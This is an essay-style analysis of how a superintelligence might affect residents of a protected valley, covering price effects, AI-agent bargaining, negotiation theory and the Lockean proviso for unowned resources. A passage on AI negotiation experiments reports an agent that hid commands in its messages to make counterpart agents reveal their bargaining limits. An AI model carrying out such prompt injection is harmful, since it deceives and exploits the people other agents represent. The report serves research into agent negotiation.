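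Higher prices can also help the poor. When shoppers in rich countries discovered quinoa, a grain from Peru and Bolivia, its price rose from $350 a tonne to a peak of $2,770. The farmers who grew it were among the poorest people in those countries, and in Peru they earned about a third as much as the people who ate it. Commentators feared malnutrition, but even the local consumers, as a group, ended up wealthier as money flowed into their communities. Wilkinson estimates that each $10 a foreign buyer spends on quinoa moves at least $13.90 from its mostly richer consumers to its mostly poorer producers, while $10 spent on wheat moves between $5 and $67 from the poor to the rich.

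Wilkinson finds it plausible that people may impose losses through the market if the stakes are low, someone else gains about as much as the victim loses, and the victim is freely trying to do the same to them. These conditions hold for rival lace makers, but not for a speculator and a starving family. They also explain why the losing candidate's complaint seems so much weaker than the family's, which neither efficiency nor property rights can explain. Wilkinson's conclusion is about what individual shoppers ought to buy, and justifying coercion would require a further argument.

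### Competition for rank

The examination is a competition for rank, in which one person can rise only if another falls. If 100 candidates each study 100 extra hours for ten places and the same ten win, they have spent 10,000 hours without changing the result. The extra study is a technological externality by the formal definition, because each candidate's work directly lowers the others' chances. An agreement to study less could benefit all of them, unless the extra study was useful in itself, as it would be for future surgeons.

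Greenwald and Stiglitz analyse competition for rank in a market where workers pay for qualifications that show employers who is better. If the qualifications do not change the overall quality of the workforce, and employers gain as much from better workers who have them as from better workers who don't, a small tax that discourages people from buying them is beneficial. So some competition for rank is wasteful even if nobody cheats. Mill's defence of competition does not cover such cases, because the general interest favours restraining them.

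Outsiders with a superintelligence's help could leave the residents far behind in wealth, skill and fame. A resident who suffers only from knowing this has much the same complaint as the devout woman who lies awake over the pigs, since both are upset by how other people live. Neither complaint should count in defining the protected domain. But rank also determines who gets things in fixed supply, such as a plot beside a lake. If richer outsiders can outbid every resident for land, the residents have a complaint that does not depend on envy, because they lose the land itself.

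### Energy in the valley

Suppose the valley's residents earn 100 a year and spend it all on 100 units of energy at 1 each. Then an AI outside the valley finds a way to get ten times as much value from each unit, so its owners can afford to pay ten times as much, and their demand raises the price to 10. The residents can now buy only 10 units, though nobody has entered the valley, fouled its air or taken anything from it.

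How badly this hurts them depends on how much energy they own:

| Units owned | At a price of 1 | At a price of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Buys 100 and has no money left | Buys 10 and falls short by 90 |
| 60 | Buys 40 and has 60 left | Buys 10 and falls short by 30 |
| 100 | Buys none and has 100 left | Buys none and has 100 left |
| 120 | Sells 20 and has 120 left | Sells 20 and has 300 left |

A rise in energy prices benefits a valley with energy to sell and ruins a valley with none. If a principle exempted price effects, how well it protected residents would therefore depend on what they owned at the start. A later section on unowned resources discusses this starting ownership.

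The price of one good can also be a misleading guide to what matters, which is whether the residents can still live as they choose. The progress that made energy expensive might also produce a stove that needs a twentieth as much of it, so 10 units would heat as many houses as 200 did before. But progress may not help enough with the things residents need in physical quantities, such as farmland.

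### When price effects should count

A harm principle for protected domains should not treat every price effect as harm. Nearly every purchase affects a price, so counting them all would give residents and outsiders a say in almost everything the other group bought. But the principle can still count some price effects. *Value, Externalities, and the Boundaries of the Market* (2020) argues that certain price effects are conceptually indistinguishable from technological ones, and that recognizing these doesn't commit us to objecting to every market transaction.

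Price effects should count when they push people below what they need to live. If the residents need 20 units of energy to survive the winter and can afford only 10, the loss is as grave as if outsiders had cut the power line. The same standard applies to the residents' own purchases. If they stockpile a medicine while people in the next town die for lack of it, they cannot claim that their purchases affect nobody else.

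Price effects should also count when someone raises a price to control people. Mill says that taxing alcohol solely to make it harder to get differs only in degree from banning it, because "Every increase of cost is a prohibition" for those who cannot pay. If a superintelligence bought up energy to make the residents abandon their way of life, it would be coercing them without crossing the ridge. If it bought the same energy to run hospitals, it would not be coercing them, though they would be just as cold and would still need help.

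In most cases the remedy should be to support the losers, not to ban the purchase. Mill thought society ought to insure all its members against extreme want, which would leave buyers and sellers free to trade. Endörfer objects that ordinary taxpayers would then bear costs that particular buyers and sellers imposed. This objection has some force when a single company ruins a single stallholder, but less when millions of buyers each move the price of energy slightly and none of them does anything wrong.

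The support would have to rise with prices. A grant of 100 would let the residents buy the 20 units they need at a price of 10, but only 10 units if the price doubled again. A guarantee of 20 units would keep them warm at any price, as long as the outsiders honoured it.

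## Bargaining over spillovers when negotiation costs almost nothing

The woman by the river and her neighbour never settled who has the right to decide where the floodwater goes, so we could not tell whether her wall harmed him. A famous argument in economics suggests that if the two can negotiate cheaply, they will end up with the same wall whoever holds the right, and only the payments will differ. AI agents might make negotiation very cheap. People could then deal with spillovers by paying one another, and a designer would have less need to separate self-regarding choices from other-regarding ones.

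### The noisy workshop

Suppose the woman has set up her workshop, which is worth 100 a month to her. The noise costs her neighbour 60, and soundproofing would cost 30. Together they gain 40 if the workshop stays noisy (100 − 60), 70 if it is soundproofed (100 − 30), and nothing if it closes.

If the neighbour has a right to quiet, she could pay him at least 60 to put up with the noise, but soundproofing is cheaper. If she has a right to make noise, he will pay up to 60 for quiet, and she will accept anything above 30 because that covers the soundproofing. Suppose they settle on 45:

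| Who holds the right | What happens | She ends up with | He ends up with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour | She soundproofs at her own expense | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| The woman | She soundproofs and he pays her 45 | 115 | −45 | 70 |

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that this holds generally. If rights are clear and negotiation costs nothing, people will trade their rights until the total value of production is as high as it can be, whoever held the rights at the start. Economists later named this the Coase theorem. In Coase's example, a rancher's cattle trample a farmer's crops, and a third steer would destroy $3 worth. If the rancher is liable, keeping that steer costs him $3 in damages. If he isn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give it up, so keeping it still costs him the $3 he could have received. A fourth steer would bring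 the total damage to $10, and a fence costs $9, so one of them would pay for a fence instead.

The noise can continue even if the theorem holds. If soundproofing cost 80, the noise would continue under either rule, because the neighbour's loss of 60 is less than the cost of stopping it.

Coase also rejected the usual picture, in which one person harms another and the law has to restrain him. He discussed a confectioner whose machinery disturbed a doctor next door. One of the machines had been running for more than 60 years, but the court found that the noise became a nuisance only when the doctor built a consulting room at the end of his garden. Stopping the machinery would have harmed the confectioner, so the harm was reciprocal, and Coase thought the problem was to avoid the more serious harm. He was right that both sides have something to lose, but this doesn't give them equal claims.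 If Alice enjoys breaking legs, she loses something when the law stops her from breaking Bob's, but Bob has the stronger claim.

Coase called costless negotiation "a very unrealistic assumption". Transaction costs are the costs of finding out whom to deal with, telling them the terms, haggling, drawing up a contract and checking that everyone keeps to it. Soundproofing makes the woman and her neighbour better off by 30 in total, so if she has the right to make noise and a deal would cost 40 to arrange, the noise continues. One firm could buy both properties and decide whether to soundproof, or the government could act as a "super-firm" and order her to do it. Coase warned that officials also cost money and make mistakes, and that doing nothing is often best. He thought regulation was most likely to help with nuisances like smoke, which affect too many people for private deals.

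### Agents that negotiate all day

Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, thinks AI agents could remove most of these costs. Everyone would have a personal agent that knew their preferences and negotiated for them continuously. In his main example, a delivery truck is about to enter a street where a child with asthma lives. The family's agent has set a high price on diesel fumes. The truck's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of a detour, and either pays the residents or reroutes the truck. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the agents drop the price to zero or even pay her to pass. Automated escrow accounts, which hold the money until both sides have done what they agreed, would do much of the enforcement.

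The same system would also affect private life. Krier imagines a health insurer offering a discount to customers who let their agents discourage them from buying sugary food. Nobody has to accept, but anyone who refuses pays more for insurance. Almost any habit that raises someone else's costs could be priced this way.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity*, also expect agents to make searching, negotiating and monitoring much cheaper. Agents' time costs little, so they can bargain with many people at once and start far in advance. But the paper points out that cheap negotiation creates spillovers of its own. When AI makes it easy to write job applications, employers receive so many that they struggle to find the right candidate. Claims for compensation could multiply in the same way if an agent could send one for every passing truck. Firms may also confuse agents by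 making prices harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues regard the overall effect on welfare as an open empirical question and explicitly leave superintelligence aside.

Agents also have to know what their owners want. People cannot describe all their preferences, and agents can misread the ones they do describe. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a comment on the chapter, Rothschild replies that we should compare agents with people, not with an all-knowing ideal. An agent may guess wrong because its owner's preferences are vague or changing. He distinguishes agents that help a person choose from agents that close the deal themselves, which do more harm when they misread someone. He also warns that large platforms could deliberately keep transaction costs high by restricting which agents can talk to each other.

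Krier accepts that the state must forbid risks as large as the release of a pathogen rather than leave them to bargaining. No fee could cover such a risk, and a person who wants to release a pathogen isn't interested in a deal.

### Who starts with the right

Before agents can bargain over noise, someone has to decide whether people have a right to make it or a right to be free of it. Krier calls this a collective choice that agents cannot make for us. He would start with existing legal rights and let democratic politics change them.

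People's protection depends mostly on which rights they hold at the start. Suppose devout outsiders would together pay $1 million a year for a valley without pork. If the residents start with the right to eat it, they can take the money or refuse it, and they owe the outsiders nothing. If the outsiders start with a right to a world without pork, the residents have to buy permission to eat it. A free market in rights would treat both as ordinary bargains. So even when bargaining is free, we still have to distinguish self-regarding from other-regarding choices to decide which rights each person starts with.

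Starting rights can also change the outcome, even without transaction costs, because they make people richer or poorer. Suppose a factory's owner gains $200 a month from being allowed to emit smoke. A poor family would want $500 a month to give up clean air but could afford to pay only $50 for it. If the family starts with the right, the air stays clean, and if the factory does, the smoke continues. Coase's result holds only if people's valuations don't depend on how much they own. That is roughly true for a small nuisance between neighbours of similar means, but it would not be true for a dispute between a farming valley and a world made rich by superintelligence. Most of that initial wealth would come from unowned resources, which the next section discusses.

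Krier would address part of this problem by having people settle some matters, such as the character of a neighbourhood, with equal votes instead of money. Someone would then have to decide which matters go to a vote.

Whoever starts with a right is also more likely to keep it because people often demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. Krier leaves open whether agents should correct for this effect or represent people as they are, which is again the choice between idealized and current preferences. An agent that "corrected" the family's price from $500 to $150 would sell their clean air for less than they would accept. Inside a protected domain, the agent should bargain for what the family wants now.

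### When nobody knows the other's price

The workshop example assumed that both neighbours knew all the numbers. In practice, the neighbour may say that the noise costs him only 35, and the woman may say that soundproofing would cost her 55. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, whatever procedure the two sides use, some deals that would benefit both will fail if each side knows only its own valuation, the possible valuations overlap, both sides are free to walk away and no outsider adds money.

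Suppose the woman has the right to make noise. The value of quiet to him is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and so is the cost to her of being quiet. Both could gain from a deal whenever his value exceeds her cost, which happens half the time. Under the best possible procedure, they make a deal only if his value exceeds her cost by at least 25, which happens about 28% of the time. Because the lost deals are the least valuable ones, the procedure still captures 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gains.

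One way to reach this figure is for both to submit a sealed price and trade at the midpoint if his is higher. If quiet is worth 60 to him and costs her 40, he does best to bid about 48 and she does best to ask for about 52, so they miss a deal that was worth 20 in total.

Faster agents would not help, because the theorem already assumes that negotiation is free. More capable agents might be better at bluffing, and Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to withhold information strategically. Neither side could gain by lying if an outsider charged the neighbour only the cost the other party states and paid her the full value he states. But the outsider would then have to cover a sum equal to the entire gain from the deal.

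Splitting the right also helps. In 1987, Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed that two people who own equal shares of something, and whose valuations come from the same range, can always get it to the one who values it more. Each might turn out to be the buyer or the seller, so neither knows which way to exaggerate. Bargaining over noise might therefore work better if each neighbour controlled half the evenings than if one controlled them all. This counts against the idea that starting rights affect only who pays. Still, even when bargaining loses a sixth of the gains, few courts or regulators would do as well.

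### From two neighbours to ten thousand

Large groups do much worse. Suppose a factory has the right to pollute, and a filter would cost $3 for each resident of a nearby town. Clean air is worth between $0 and $10 to each resident, and $5 on average. In a town of 10,000, the filter costs $30,000 and is worth about $50,000. But what one resident says clean air is worth will almost never decide whether the town can afford the filter, so each can save money by claiming not to care. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that in cases like this, the chance of getting the filter falls towards zero as the group grows, under any scheme that pays for itself and lets people opt out.

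Krier imagines 10,000 residents whose agents form a coalition in a nanosecond and name a single price for accepting a factory's emissions. Even at that speed, the coalition can't name the right price without learning the least each member would accept, and members have a reason to overstate that amount so they are paid more.

He has an answer to people who hold out for absurd sums. Homeowners could join a "bargaining club", in which each privately enters the lowest payment he or she would accept and software turns the numbers into one offer to the developer. Krier argues that exaggerating would be pointless, because it might kill the deal and everyone receives the same price anyway. Suppose that nine homeowners would accept 10 each, the tenth would accept 100, and the developer would pay up to 500. The club could set the price in several ways:

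- It could pay everyone enough to satisfy the tenth. That comes to 1,000, so the deal fails, although the ten of them need only 190 in total.
- It could pay each member what he or she entered. The developer can afford that, but now exaggerating pays.
- It could divide 190 equally. The tenth homeowner then gets 19 for something worth 100 to her, and she has not agreed to it.

A club might sensibly let a large majority overrule a dissenting member about an ugly building, but overruling her on choices inside a protected domain would defeat the purpose of protecting it.

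Krier's other remedy is an "option fee", under which people regularly pay a percentage of whatever price they claim. The fee would discourage bluffing, but people who are sincerely attached to something would have to pay it too. At 1% a year, a woman who would not leave her home for less than $10 million would pay $100,000 a year to stay.

Even if everyone knew how much the others valued a deal, people could still leave others to pay for it. Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson made this point in 2000 with a model in which people first decide whether to join a negotiation, and those who join then bargain perfectly. Suppose ten households would each gain 30 if a mill upstream stopped fouling the water, and stopping it would cost 100. Any four could cover the cost, but a household that expects four others to join does better by staying out. If they all decide once, at the same time and with the same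 odds, and those who join share the cost equally, each household joins about one time in eight. Four or more join only about 3% of the time, so the households almost always miss a deal that would bring them a total benefit of 300 at a cost of 100.

Agents could improve on this by signing conditional pledges, in which each household pays 10 only if all ten sign. If the households kept to that condition, nobody could benefit without paying. But if one refused to sign, the other nine would still gain by paying the mill themselves, and the tenth household knows it. Agents that could irrevocably bind their owners to the condition would make the threat not to pay credible, but then one stubborn household could ruin the deal for everyone.

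Groups can also fail to settle because some members always have a better offer elsewhere. Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen showed in 1981 that this can happen with as few as three parties. Suppose two workshops and a neighbour can gain 120 by all agreeing, while any two of them can gain 90 by a deal that excludes the third. If they split the 120 equally, two of them can leave and take 45 each instead of 40. The third can then offer one of them 50, and the cycle continues. No division of the 120 prevents this, because giving every pair at least 90 would take 135. In Aivazian and Callen's example, involving two factories and a laundry, a stable agreement existed if the factories were liable for their smoke but not if they weren't, so whether bargaining could settle depended on who held the initial right. A binding contract would end the cycle once all three had signed it, but until then some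 pair always has a reason to sign without the third.

### Paying people not to be a nuisance

If people can earn money by stopping a nuisance, some will start one. Suppose the woman has the right to make noise and no use for a steam hammer. She might buy one anyway, because her neighbour would pay up to 60 a month not to hear it. Coase accepted that the rancher might enlarge his herd to extract a bigger payment, and that a farmer with a right to damages might plant crops that cost more to grow than they would fetch, so that the cattle could trample them. But he argued that these are manoeuvres before a bargain and don't affect what people produce in the long run.

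That reply overlooks the money spent on the hammer, which is lost even if nobody ever uses it, and the neighbour's loss to a threat that gained the woman nothing but his payment. Easy negotiation makes the problem worse, since an agent could make a thousand such threats in a morning. A rule could require payment only for giving up something a person would have done anyway. But applying it would require knowing what the woman would have done if nobody had been willing to pay her, which is the same baseline problem that made harm hard to define.

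Some of those affected cannot bargain at all. The pigs have no money, infants cannot instruct an agent, and the residents' great-grandchildren do not exist yet. If the residents sold the right to pollute their river forever, the buyers would owe nothing to the people who later had to drink from it. We could appoint agents for those who cannot bargain, but these clients have no current preferences, or none that settle the matter, so the agents would have to act on somebody's judgement of what the clients need.

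### Experiments with AI negotiators

Several recent experiments tested how well AI agents bargain for people. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade and at what price. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then negotiated with one another for a week without consulting the employees. They agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. One employee ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

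The company also ran three parallel markets in which nobody exchanged any goods. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as their agent. People with Opus completed about two more deals each. The same item sold for $2.68 more when Opus was the seller and $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer, and the median price was $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results.

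The participants were volunteers from one company trading mostly cheap items, so the gap may be larger or smaller in other markets. It is more troubling that they didn't notice the gap, because people who don't know they are losing won't ask for a better agent. Krier suggests giving everyone vouchers for a basic agent, as governments provide public defenders. But basic agents would leave the valley's residents badly outmatched if a superintelligence negotiated for the other side.

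Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents ordered from businesses' agents. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Customers gained if an order met all their requirements, and gained more if it cost less. When the agents received the three best matches for each request, the best models came close to the highest possible gains. With an ordinary search, customers gained less when agents received lists of 100 options than when they received lists of three, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. In a separate test, agents took the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, and hardly ever the third, so the speed of a business's reply mattered far more than the quality of its offer. Much stronger models released since then may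 have overcome these weaknesses, but the results show that an agent able to consider hundreds of offers may not do so.

In the largest of these tests, a tournament reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for agents that all ran on a small model, GPT-4o-mini. The agents then negotiated about 120,000 times over a chair, a lease and a job. Agents whose instructions stressed warmth reached more deals but got less out of each one. Dominant agents took a larger share of the value in the deals they made, but in negotiations over several issues they and their counterparts created less value in total.

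The agent that claimed the most value for itself had been instructed to cheat. It hid commands in its messages that made other agents reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed for terms close to their limits. Its counterparts rated it among the worst in the tournament. The overall winner planned carefully before each negotiation and kept its plans hidden from such attacks. Myerson and Satterthwaite's problem arises because both sides keep secrets, but when these attacks exposed only one side's secrets, the other side took the gains.

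All three experiments tested buying, selling and contracts between two parties. None included an outsider harmed by the deal, so the results show how well agents bargain but give little evidence of how they would handle smoke that drifts over a whole town.

### A broker who knows every price

A superintelligence might know everyone's valuations without asking, in which case private information would no longer prevent good deals. The superintelligence could tell the woman and her neighbour that quiet is worth 60 to him and costs her 30, and propose that he pay her 45. Bluffing would be useless. As long as either of them could refuse, the superintelligence would act as a broker.

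But people can free ride even when nothing is secret. In the mill example, everybody knew what clean water was worth to everyone else, and the deal still failed because each household could stay out of it. To guarantee the outcome, the superintelligence would have to charge the households whether they agreed or not. It would then be a planner, much like the government that Coase described as a super-firm, but far better informed. The tenth homeowner and the three parties who keep changing partners present the same problem. Perfect knowledge would make the best outcome for a large group easier to calculate, but somebody would still have to impose it.

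Krier rejects the idea of a single all-knowing AI as the "central planner's fallacy". He expects many specialized agents, partly because running one general model for every task would be expensive. Following Hayek, he also argues that much of what people know and want is tacit and revealed only in their choices. This is a reasonable objection to human planners but a less convincing one to a superintelligence that could predict those choices, and Krier may be wrong about how AI will develop. Even a perfect prediction would have the same flaw as Gibbard's rule, because predicting that the woman would accept 45 does not mean she has accepted it. A designer could let a superintelligence propose any deal about matters inside the protected domain, but require actual consent from everyone whose rights the deal affected. The residents would then lose some deals that would have suited them all, as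 Prude and Lewd did.

The superintelligence might also be a party to the bargain. Suppose the outsiders want a metal under the valley floor that is worth 1,000 to them, and the residents would sell for anything above 60. A negotiator who knew this could offer 61 and refuse to go higher. Both sides would gain, but the outsiders would get 939 of the total gain of 940. The residents could protect themselves only by committing in advance to reject low offers, by keeping their minimum price secret, which may be impossible, or by having an equally capable agent on their side.

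### Contracts with whoever holds power

Bargaining also requires someone to enforce the agreements. If the truck's owner refuses to pay the clean air fee, Krier says, the residents need a court, so he keeps the state as a guarantor of contracts. But no higher authority can enforce the state's own promises. The economist Daron Acemoglu made this objection to what he called a "political Coase theorem". A ruler and his subjects might both gain if the subjects paid him to stop seizing property. But he could keep seizing it after they paid, and because they know this, they don't pay.

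Krier replies that public records of every deal would make theft and bribery riskier for politicians, and that automated audits would make corruption easier to detect. These measures help when rulers fear voters, judges or rivals. They would do little for the people in the valley, because the superintelligence that broke a promise to them would also run the courts and audits beyond the ridge.

The residents could reduce the danger by trading in small steps. If they handed over one load of metal for each month's energy, they would lose a month's supply if the promise were broken. That works only until the metal runs out, or until the outsiders find it easier to take the metal than to trade for it. For a promise to last longer, the designers would have to make it part of the superintelligence's goals before it gained power over the valley, since the residents would have no way to enforce a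 promise they traded for later.

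## Unowned resources and the Lockean proviso

The valley's residents need metal, fuel and sunlight for much of what they choose to do, and so does everyone outside. A filter can keep smoke away from the next town, but two owners cannot both use up the same ton of fuel. Competition for resources threatens every protected domain, because even reading a novel at home takes paper and heat. If taking resources always counted as harm to others, the residents could do almost nothing without permission, but if it never did, outsiders could take everything beyond the ridge, and the residents would be free to make choices they had no means to carry out.

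Most unowned resources lie beyond Earth, where a superintelligence could reach them first. *How to make the future better* cites the grabbing of unowned resources in the solar system as a reason space governance could be important. The best-known rule for such cases is the Lockean proviso, which requires whoever takes unowned resources to leave "enough, and as good" for others. Philosophers interpret it so differently that the valley can claim thousands of galaxies on some readings and none on others.

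### Locke on acorns, rivers and fields

In his *Second Treatise* (1689), John Locke believed that God gave the earth to humanity in common, so he had to explain how anyone could come to own part of it without asking everyone else. He argues in section 27 that people own themselves and their labour. A man who gathers acorns joins his labour to them, and they become his, "at least where there is enough, and as good left in common for others". Locke says the man would have starved if he had needed everyone's consent first.

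In section 33, Locke argues that nobody can complain about someone who leaves as much as another person can use, because the taker "does as good as take nothing at all". A man who takes a long drink from a river injures nobody, because the others still have a whole river. Locke also says people may take only as much as they can use before it spoils. Smith's *Some Qualifications in Locke's Theory of Property* treats this second limit separately from the proviso.

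Waldron argued in 1979 that the spoilage limit is the only one Locke intended. On his reading, the words about leaving enough describe what happened when the world was nearly empty, and don't restrict what people may take once it fills up. The phrase "at least where" fits this reading, since it gives one case in which labour certainly creates ownership without ruling out others. When Locke considers the objection that someone might take as much as he likes, he answers it with the spoilage limit alone. A strict requirement to leave enough for others would also forbid hungry people to eat once food ran short, which is an odd result for a theory that starts from everyone's right to stay alive. But Locke also says that nobody may enclose common land in England without the commoners' consent, partly because the remainder would not be as good for them as the whole had been, and this counts against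 Waldron's reading.

The spoilage limit alone would do little to protect the valley, because iron ore doesn't rot and a superintelligence could probably find a use for every star. *Sufficiency and freedom in Locke's theory of property* finds a further limit in Locke's concern for people's moral as well as material preservation. On this reading, very large holdings conflict with that concern because they foster arbitrary power, even if everyone else has enough to survive. The proviso may be a good rule whether or not Locke meant it as one.

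### Six people and five asteroids

Taken literally, the proviso seems to forbid all ownership as soon as there is a shortage, an argument Nozick set out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. For example, if six people each want an asteroid and there are only five, the proviso seems to forbid anyone from owning one.

1. The fifth person to take an asteroid leaves none for the sixth, so the proviso forbids it.
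2. The fourth person therefore took the last asteroid that anyone was allowed to take. That left the fifth person with nothing he could rightfully own, so the proviso forbids the fourth taking too.
3. The same reasoning applies to the third, the second and the first.

So a shortage at the end makes even the first taking wrong, although four asteroids were still free at the time. Spafford (2023), in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, accepts a conclusion of this kind, arguing that any appropriation of natural resources leaves others worse off in a way the proviso rules out, so nobody owns any. This would stop outsiders from owning the stars, but it might not help the residents much, because the outsiders would get there first and any fuel they burned would be gone whether or not they had owned it.

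The philosopher David Schmidtz rejects the assumption that taking something leaves less for latecomers. He thinks that letting people appropriate resources produces more for those who come later, according to Kinsella's *Down with the Lockean Proviso* (2009). Locke similarly argued that if ten enclosed acres of farmland yield as much as a hundred wild ones, whoever encloses ten has in effect given ninety acres to mankind. This argument is strong for fields, which feed people every year if someone looks after them, but weaker for a star's fuel, which can be burned only once. Latecomers might still benefit from whatever the owner builds with the fuel, but only if the owner shares it or sells it at a price they can afford.

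### Nozick's baseline and Cohen's objection

Nozick avoids the regress by separating two kinds of loss. When the asteroids run out, the sixth person loses the chance to own one, and he may also lose the free use of one. Nozick counts only the loss of use, and only if it leaves the person worse off, all things considered, than if the thing had stayed unowned. An owner can compensate him for that loss. So nobody may take the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever he likes, but someone who takes an asteroid wrongs nobody if cheaper metal makes up for the others' loss of use.

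This reading has two advantages. It lets people use scarce resources, and it guarantees that an appropriation leaves nobody poorer than he would have been without it. Kinsella quotes an argument that rejects Nozick's version along with several others, partly on the grounds that nobody can compare how well off different people are. That objection seems misplaced, since Nozick's test compares each person only with how he would otherwise have fared.

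G. A. Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, raised a more serious objection. Nozick asks only how people would have fared if the resource had stayed unowned, and ignores every other arrangement they might have had. Suppose Ann and Ben gather 50 sacks of grain each from an unowned field. Ann encloses it and organizes the work so that the two of them harvest 160. She pays Ben 50 and keeps 110. Ben is no worse off than before, so Nozick's proviso is satisfied, even though Ann gets the entire gain because she enclosed the field first. If Ben had enclosed it first, he could have had the 110, and if they had owned it together, they might have had 80 each.

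Nozick's defenders can correctly reply that no system could give everyone the best of their alternatives. Either Ann or Ben could have had 110 sacks, but there weren't enough for both to have that many. That doesn't justify choosing the unowned field as the baseline. Cohen's objection shows that the choice needs a reason, and Ann's getting there first is a poor one. It is an even worse reason in the valley, where outsiders would be first because they had a superintelligence and the residents had declined to live under it.

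### Enough to live on and room to act

On a sufficiency reading, people may take what they like as long as everyone else can still get enough, which may mean enough to survive or enough to live independently. We can apply this reading without guessing how people would have fared without property. It also fits Locke's starting point, everyone's right to preservation, which can hardly support a system of property that starves someone.

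Sufficiency is harder to define when resources could buy very long lives. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* replies to a scenario in which people's wealth before advanced AI shapes permanent claims to galaxies. It points out that 1,000 galaxies hold about 1,000 times as much usable energy as one. Most luxuries soon stop adding much to a person's life, but extra years may not, and the number of years available could grow almost in proportion to a person's resources. So "enough" might have no natural stopping point, though it does for a resident who wants an ordinary human lifetime.

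In *The Self-Ownership Proviso*, Eric Mack focuses on what people can do rather than how much they have. He starts from the libertarian idea that people own their bodies, talents and energies, which are powers for acting on the world. If someone built a wall around a sleeping man without touching him, the man would still own his hands but could do almost nothing with them. Mack's proviso therefore forbids people to use their property in ways that severely disable others' power to interact with the world. In *Self-ownership, Marxism, and egalitarianism* (2002), he uses the proviso to show, in reply to Cohen, that self-ownership need not leave the propertyless helpless.

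*The self-ownership proviso* (2018) argues that self-ownership cannot ground this constraint. If owning myself means only that nobody may use my body without my consent, it is unclear why I should have any claim on things outside it. Daniel Russell discusses a different conception, on which the self extends beyond the body and owning it includes a right to control some external things. On that view, a farmer who lost all access to land would lose part of the self she owns. Rodgers (2021), in *The Role of Nature in the Self-Ownership Proviso*, finds Mack's proviso plausible but doubts that we can apply it without asking what unowned nature would have allowed people to do, which Mack wanted to avoid. The valley's residents could never have reached another star in unowned nature, so if that is the measure, losing the stars does not disable them.

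Sufficiency and Mack's proviso both leave the residents dependent on whoever owns the rest. *The Lockean Enough-and-as-Good Proviso* (2012) argues that Locke's proviso and his modern followers' versions of it subject some people to the arbitrary will of others. Someone on Earth who dislikes one employer or landlord can often find another, but the residents may have no alternative if a single superintelligence manages everything beyond the ridge.

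### Equal shares

Left-libertarians agree that people own themselves but hold that nobody has a better claim than anyone else to natural resources, which nobody made. In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), Hillel Steiner argued that everyone is entitled to an equal share of the value of these resources and may take more if they pay the others for the excess. In *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003), Michael Otsuka instead required whoever takes unowned resources to leave others able to acquire an equally advantageous share. Under this rule, a disabled person might be due a larger share than someone who can earn a good living without help.

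The case for equal shares is much stronger for stars than for farms. A farmer can say that her work created most of her land's value, but nobody's work created a galaxy, and reaching it first with a better machine doesn't change that. Equal shares also stop the regress, as long as we know how many people have a claim. With five asteroids and six people, each person may take five-sixths of an asteroid's worth and leave as much for each of the others.

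Otsuka's version fits the valley less well because he measures welfare by the self-interested preferences people would have after ideal deliberation with full information. The size of the residents' share would therefore depend on preferences they don't have, although they had asked to live by the ones they do. Steiner avoids this problem by comparing the value of the resources rather than the welfare each owner would get from them.

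### How much there is to divide

The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so even light leaving Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies we can see. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that this light can reach only galaxies now within 16.5 billion light years. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives 16.6 billion. Ord estimates that this region contains about 20 billion galaxies (rounded up from 17.5 billion) and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. *A Map of the Universe* gives about 2 × 10²¹ stars.

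Divided equally among 8 billion people, this gives

20 billion galaxies ÷ 8 billion people = 2.5 galaxies each

or at least 125 billion stars per person. The valley's 10,000 residents could claim 25,000 galaxies.

Nozick's baseline gives the residents no share of the stars. They have no spaceships, so if the stars had stayed unowned, the residents would only have looked at them. They could object if outsiders blocked their sunlight. Generously, we could credit each resident with an equal share of all the sunlight that falls on Earth, which is about 25 megawatts on Ord's figures. An equal share of all the starlight in the reachable universe would be about 2 × 10²⁹ times as much. The outsiders could also take nearly all the Sun's output without breaching Nozick's proviso, because only one part in two billion falls on Earth.

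The estimate of 20 billion is uncertain. Ord took the density of galaxies from *The Evolution of Galaxy Number Density at z < 8 and its Implications* (2016), where the total depends strongly on the smallest galaxy included. Ships would also travel slower than light, and at a tenth of its speed they could reach only a thousandth of the matter, which would shrink the valley's share to 25 galaxies.

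Ord also assumes that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, stays constant. *DESI Dark Secrets* (2025) describes evidence that it changes, but only at about three sigma, which physicists treat as suggestive, not conclusive. In the model that fits those data, the acceleration would eventually end, and far more galaxies might come within reach. But Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026), in *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, found that unevenly distributed matter could create a false appearance of change. In their simulations, dark energy was constant on average, yet one of 20 imaginary observers inferred values like those in the real data. None of these uncertainties brings an equal share anywhere near Nozick's baseline.

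### The valley's claim under each reading

Suppose each resident needs ten kilowatts to have enough, which is several times what humanity now uses per person by Ord's figures. The whole valley then needs 100 megawatts, which outsiders could supply from a tiny fraction of one star's output.

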